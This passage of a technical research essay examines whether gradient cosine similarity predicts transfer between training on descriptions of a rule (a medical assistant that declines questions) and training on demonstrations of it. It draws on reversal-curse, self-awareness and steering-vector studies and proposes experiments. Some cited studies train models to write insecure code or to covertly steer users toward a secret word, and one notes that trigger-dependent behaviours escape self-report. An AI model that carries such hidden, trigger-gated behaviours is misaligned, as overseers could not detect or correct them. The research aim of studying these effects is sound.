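These values are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Storing the rule gives a cosine of zero only if the model never applies stored rules. If it applies them strongly, pure retrieval gives the higher cosine. A high cosine is therefore evidence that the description affects the refusal, but it gives very little information about how.

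*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), which proposes a way to reward reasoning in language models, relies on a similar inference. Its hypothesis is that two responses have a gradient cosine near 1 whenever they implement the same reasoning process, because a training step on either one changes the same circuits. The method gives correct answers a larger reward if their gradients align with an expert's. This assumes the converse, that aligned gradients mean the same reasoning, which doesn't follow from the hypothesis. In the three-number model, the converse fails for descriptions and refusals.

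### From a low cosine to the retrieval account

A near-zero cosine before training also doesn't show that the model stored the rule somewhere separate and retrieved it later, even if training on the descriptions makes the model refuse. If the model could already retrieve and apply such rules, the cosine should have been positive, as in the lower rows of the table.

There is also a more general objection. Over many small steps of plain gradient descent on descriptions, the total change in the refusal's loss is approximately

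$$\Delta L_{\text{dem}} \approx -\eta \sum_t g_{\text{dem}}(\theta_t)\cdot g_{\text{desc}}(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters at step $t$. If this loss falls, by *any* mechanism, the dot product must have been positive at some point, unless the steps were too large for the approximation. A low cosine before training followed by transfer therefore needs one of four explanations, and all of them are open to both accounts.

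The simplest reason a low similarity can still matter is that small effects add up over many training steps. Suppose the gradients for a description of refusing and for a demonstrated refusal both have length 1, their cosine similarity stays at 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.01. After 10,000 steps of training on the description, the loss on the refusal would have fallen by about 1. If the refusal were a single word, its probability would rise from 1% to about 2.7%.

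Curvature could also produce transfer. If all three numbers in the three-number model start at zero, the refusal's gradient with respect to $s$ and $r$ is zero, so training on a description that changes only those two has no first-order effect on the refusal. But if that training raises both to 1, the log-odds of refusing rise by 1.

If the description raises only $s$, the model's behaviour doesn't change until some later training raises $r$. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model. Fine-tuning on questions about some facts gives access to other stored facts that it never revisits, if the questions cover enough of the ways pretraining expressed the facts. With too little coverage, the facts stay inaccessible. By analogy, training on chats in which an assistant follows *other* described rules might be enough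 to make it follow the medical one.

The optimiser's scaling could also explain transfer when the cosine is zero. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (-0.1, 1) have a cosine of zero, but if Adam's $\sqrt{v}$ is (10, 1), dividing each gradient by the fourth root of $v$ raises the cosine to 0.27. No published experiment appears to have tested whether curvature or scaling causes transfer between descriptions and demonstrations, so both explanations are based only on the formulas.

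More evidence supports the remaining explanation, that alignment develops during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a difference between tags, and if that difference was real, it can only have come from training.

### Symmetry and the reversal curse

To first order, training on one document affects a second as much as training on the second affects the first, because both effects depend on the same dot product of gradients. The reversal curse seems to conflict with this symmetry, because learning "A is B" often does not teach a model "B is A".

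In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They stated some facts with the name first and others with the description first, then asked about each fact in both orders. The table gives the largest model's accuracy.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
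|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

This result is consistent with symmetry, which implies that "A is B" should teach "B is A" exactly as well as "B is A" teaches "A is B". Here neither teaches the other, as we would expect if the two sentences' gradients have no overlap specific to the fact. For facts stated with the name first, the correct name was also no more probable than a random one when the model was given the description, so the failure was not limited to the model's top answer.

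The reversal curse shows that training a model on one sentence may not teach it another that states the same fact. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient is "myopic". A step on "A is B" improves the prediction of B from A, but the loss does not reward predicting A from B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) shows this mathematically for a simplified transformer, in which a training sequence that ends in B updates only B's row of a weight matrix and the reversed sequence updates only A's row. The two gradients have no nonzero entries in common, so their dot product is zero.

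Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that avoid the reversal curse by hiding parts of a sentence and making the model fill them in. A four-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with one such method correctly answered 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to 0% when the training never required the model to predict the first entity. Even in the successful models, the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored them as two separate entries. A model could likewise learn to state a rule and to follow it separately, since training on a description of the medical assistant never requires the model to predict "Sorry" after a question about an earache.

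Berglund and colleagues came close to comparing descriptions and demonstrations in one experiment. They trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions, along with examples of 1,000 of them in use. For the other 100, the models saw only the instruction. When the instruction put the question first ("Answer *this question* with *this answer*"), the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time. When it put the answer first ("Answer with *this answer* when you see *this question*"), accuracy was below 7%, which the researchers attribute to chance.

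The instructions contain the exact question and answer, so a model could succeed by continuing a memorised string, which the medical assistant cannot do. The experiment would still be a very good test of the gradient cosine, because the two kinds of instruction have almost the same words and format but very different effects. If the cosine between an instruction and its example is no higher for the question-first order, the cosine is not measuring transfer.

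Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reproduced the reversal curse by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, though the model answered almost all the same reversed questions correctly when the facts were in its prompt. But fine-tuning produced some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger system of categories and properties. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. If so, a description could have a cosine near zero with a refusal and still contribute to transfer in combination with other documents.

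### Training on demonstrations and asking for a description

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so transfer from demonstrations to descriptions is also relevant. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can describe behaviours they have learned only from examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments. They trained one model to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to steer the user into saying a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The risk-taking model described itself correctly every time and the insecure coder 82% of the time. For the secret words "ring" and "spring", the figures were 72% and 68%.

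These effects look much larger than the one Meinke and Evans found for descriptions, but the models, behaviours, amounts of training and measures all differ, and one-word answers about risk are easy to influence. A fair comparison would use the same model, documents and learning rate in both directions, and measure changes in loss.

Even a fair comparison of full training runs could show unequal effects without contradicting the formula, because training on descriptions and training on demonstrations move the parameters to different places, and Adam adapts its scaling to the data. If the effects were unequal, the cosine before training would not be enough to explain the final result.

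Imran and colleagues have some evidence that the two directions can diverge. Over seven rounds of demonstrations, GPT-4o's answers became steadily more like Axolotl's, but from the second round onwards it became less likely to say it was Axolotl, apart from a rise in round five. By the sixth round it was less likely to say so than before the demonstrations began. If the same parameters produced the behaviour and the self-description, we would expect both to increase. However, Imran and colleagues point out that the model may have forgotten its earlier training, and they tested only one chatbot in this way.

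### The steering-vector result

The fixed vector that Wang and colleagues found would connect descriptions and demonstrations without a lookup. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a low-rank adapter on a single layer, the vector it added pointed along almost the same line for a training example as for an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Training such a *steering vector* directly could also reproduce the effect. They hypothesise that the model already has a general representation of a concept such as risk, which many of its circuits use, and that fine-tuning finds this representation.

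If descriptions of the medical assistant work like this, they should push the activations toward refusing in the same direction as the demonstrations do. But the ordinary gradient cosine could easily miss this similarity, because it is the product of the cosine between the activations and the cosine between the error signals. If these are 0.1 and 0.5, the gradient cosine is only 0.05. The researcher would do better to compare the two documents' gradients with respect to an imagined vector of zeros added to a layer's output at every position. Each of these gradients is the sum of the document's error signals, so their cosine in this example would be 0.5. Each also has only a few thousand entries and needs no compression.

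A constant vector also has a weakness as an explanation of medical refusals because it acts on every question. If it were the explanation, the medical description should align nearly as well with a refusal to answer a tax question. Wang and colleagues did find that a fixed vector could produce risky choices only when a trigger was present, because the rest of the network then responded differently. But in that case the model could not report that it had a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also cites findings that such effects weaken when a behaviour depends on a trigger. A rule limited to medical questions may be more like a trigger-dependent behaviour than a general taste for risk.

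A low cosine can also mislead, because different directions can evidently serve the same purpose. In one task, Wang and colleagues had a model identify a numerical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. They trained a steering vector for the same function with five random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosines with one another. If a vector trained on descriptions has a low cosine with one trained on refusals, the researcher should check whether two vectors trained on refusals have a higher cosine with each other.

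### The small-transformer result

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied transfer in a transformer with one attention layer. The training data included where each person lives, but the language they speak for only some of them. They tested whether the model could infer that a new resident of Paris speaks French. In an experiment with 80 symbolic "people" and 20 pairs of facts and implications, the training data included the implication for one person in four.

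One version of the model has separate output and value matrices, $W_O$ and $W_V$, and the other has a single matrix in place of their product. Both can represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices made the right inferences. Gradient descent on the separate matrices favours a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which encourages the model to reuse a few patterns for many people. With the single matrix, gradient descent favours a small sum of squared entries, so entries that aren't needed to fit the training data stay at zero.

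Huang and colleagues did not measure gradient cosines, but the cosines can be worked out from their simple model. With the single matrix, learning that someone lives in Paris changes the scores for French and Japanese equally. The gradient for that fact is therefore no better aligned with that for the right language than with that for a wrong one, so the excess cosine is zero throughout training.

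With separate matrices, each person $p$ has a vector $v_p$ and each answer $a$ has a vector $o_a$. The person's contribution to an answer's score is $o_a \cdot v_p$. The gradients of the two losses with respect to $v_p$ are

$$\bar{o} - o_{\text{Paris}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{o}' - o_{\text{French}},$$

where $\bar{o}$ and $\bar{o}'$ are averages of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. These gradients align if the vectors for Paris and French point in similar directions. Training on people with both facts brings the two vectors together, so the excess cosine should start near zero and rise. In this model, $v_p$ stores the fact and also produces the implication, so the distinction between the training-time and retrieval accounts largely disappears.

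For descriptions, this suggests that a model must first see both descriptions and demonstrations of some assistants before the description of a new one aligns with a behaviour. It would then align with the behaviour that usually accompanied such descriptions, whether or not that behaviour follows from them. Huang and colleagues found that five real models with seven to nine billion parameters learned arbitrary associations too, such as between a person's sport and their taste in music, from as few as four people per pair. If every assistant that declined medical questions in training also replied in French, a new description of declining might align with French replies. A high cosine can therefore reflect what occurred together in training rather than what the description means.

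The comparison also shows that the cosine depends on how a model arranges its parameters, since two models that can compute the same functions have different cosines. A result for a low-rank adapter may therefore not hold for the full weights.

### Testing the prediction with one small step

The most basic test is whether the gradients predict the effect of a training step. The researcher averages the gradients of 64 medical descriptions and uses the result to take one step of plain gradient descent. The researcher measures the log-odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" for medical questions before and after the step, then compares the change with the prediction of the formula given earlier for Meinke and Evans's experiment.

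Halving the learning rate should halve the actual change in loss. If the change falls to a quarter instead, curvature causes most of it. The weights need at least 32-bit precision, because rounding can otherwise erase a very small step. The researcher should repeat the test for the control descriptions and for all 14 behaviours, then compare predicted and actual changes. To check the code, the researcher can take a step on the refusals and measure the change in the description's loss, which should equal the change in the refusals' loss after a step on the description.

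Agreement between the predicted and measured one-step changes would only confirm that the mathematics holds for a large model. It would be more useful to know whether the behaviours with the largest predicted changes also show the most transfer after full training. If they do, the gradients can be used to predict with little compute which descriptions will work, even if the mechanism remains unknown. If the one-step predictions are accurate but unrelated to the final transfer, something later in training must explain the transfer.

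### Following the cosine through training

To find out when alignment appears, the researcher trains two copies of the model. One sees only descriptions of the medical assistant. The other also sees descriptions and demonstrations of unrelated behaviours, such as giving distances in miles. At checkpoints, for example after 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, the researcher measures the excess cosine, the dot product and the log-odds of refusing, and checks whether the model can state the rule.

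The descriptions used for measurement should be new paraphrases, because once a model has memorised a document, the gradient from that document becomes very small, and what remains may have little to do with the rule it describes.

| Excess cosine | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Positive from the start in both copies | The model could already connect such descriptions with behaviour |
| Rises only in the copy with unrelated demonstrations | The model learned from other behaviours to make use of descriptions |
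| Rises in both copies | Training on the descriptions is enough to create the alignment |
| Stays near zero although refusals increase | Small effects, large steps or the optimiser's scaling produced the transfer |

Whether the model first states the rule or follows it may hint at the mechanism. Under the retrieval account, the model should be able to state the rule before it starts to follow it. If refusals increase first, that would favour the training-time account, although a model may encode a rule before it can state it.

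The researcher can also add up the predicted changes over all the steps and compare the total with the actual change in the refusal's loss. For training with Adam, each prediction uses the dot product between the refusal's gradient and the optimiser's real update.

### Removing the demonstration direction

A correlation between cosine and transfer would not prove that the overlap causes the transfer. To test this, the researcher can remove the overlap during training and see whether transfer still occurs. Let $\hat{d}$ be the average gradient for "Sorry" minus the average gradient for "Sure" on a set of medical questions, scaled to length 1. If $u$ is the update that the optimiser would make after a batch of descriptions, the model receives

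$$u' = u - (u \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

instead. The projection has to come after Adam's rescaling, which could otherwise put some of the direction back. The researcher should recompute $\hat{d}$ regularly, because it changes as the model trains.

To first order, this procedure guarantees that the average log-odds stay the same on the questions used to compute $\hat{d}$. A lack of transfer on those questions would therefore be uninformative, so the researcher must test the model on new medical questions and on the replies it writes. A comparison run should subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction, to check that any loss of transfer isn't just caused by disturbing the training. Both models should also learn to state the rule equally well.

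Bozoukov and colleagues ran a related test on activations. They took steering vectors that made a model describe itself as risk-seeking, removed the component along the vectors for insecure code, and found that the model still described itself correctly in 92 to 100% of responses. They conclude that the two kinds of self-description are independent. But the cosines between the vectors were already between -0.27 and 0.19, so the removal left at least 96% of each vector's length and was very unlikely to change the result. In training on descriptions, each removal may also take away very little, but the removals add up over the whole run.

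If transfer disappears on new questions, the overlap was necessary for it. This result would still fit both accounts, since $\hat{d}$ also includes the weights that store the rule if the model retrieves it. To tell them apart, the researcher can find the layer at which refusal is determined by copying activations between models, as described earlier. A second pair of runs then removes $\hat{d}$ only before that layer in one run and only from that layer onwards in the other. If transfer persists after removal from the earlier layers but not from the later ones, the description was probably acting on the refusal itself. The opposite result would favour retrieval.
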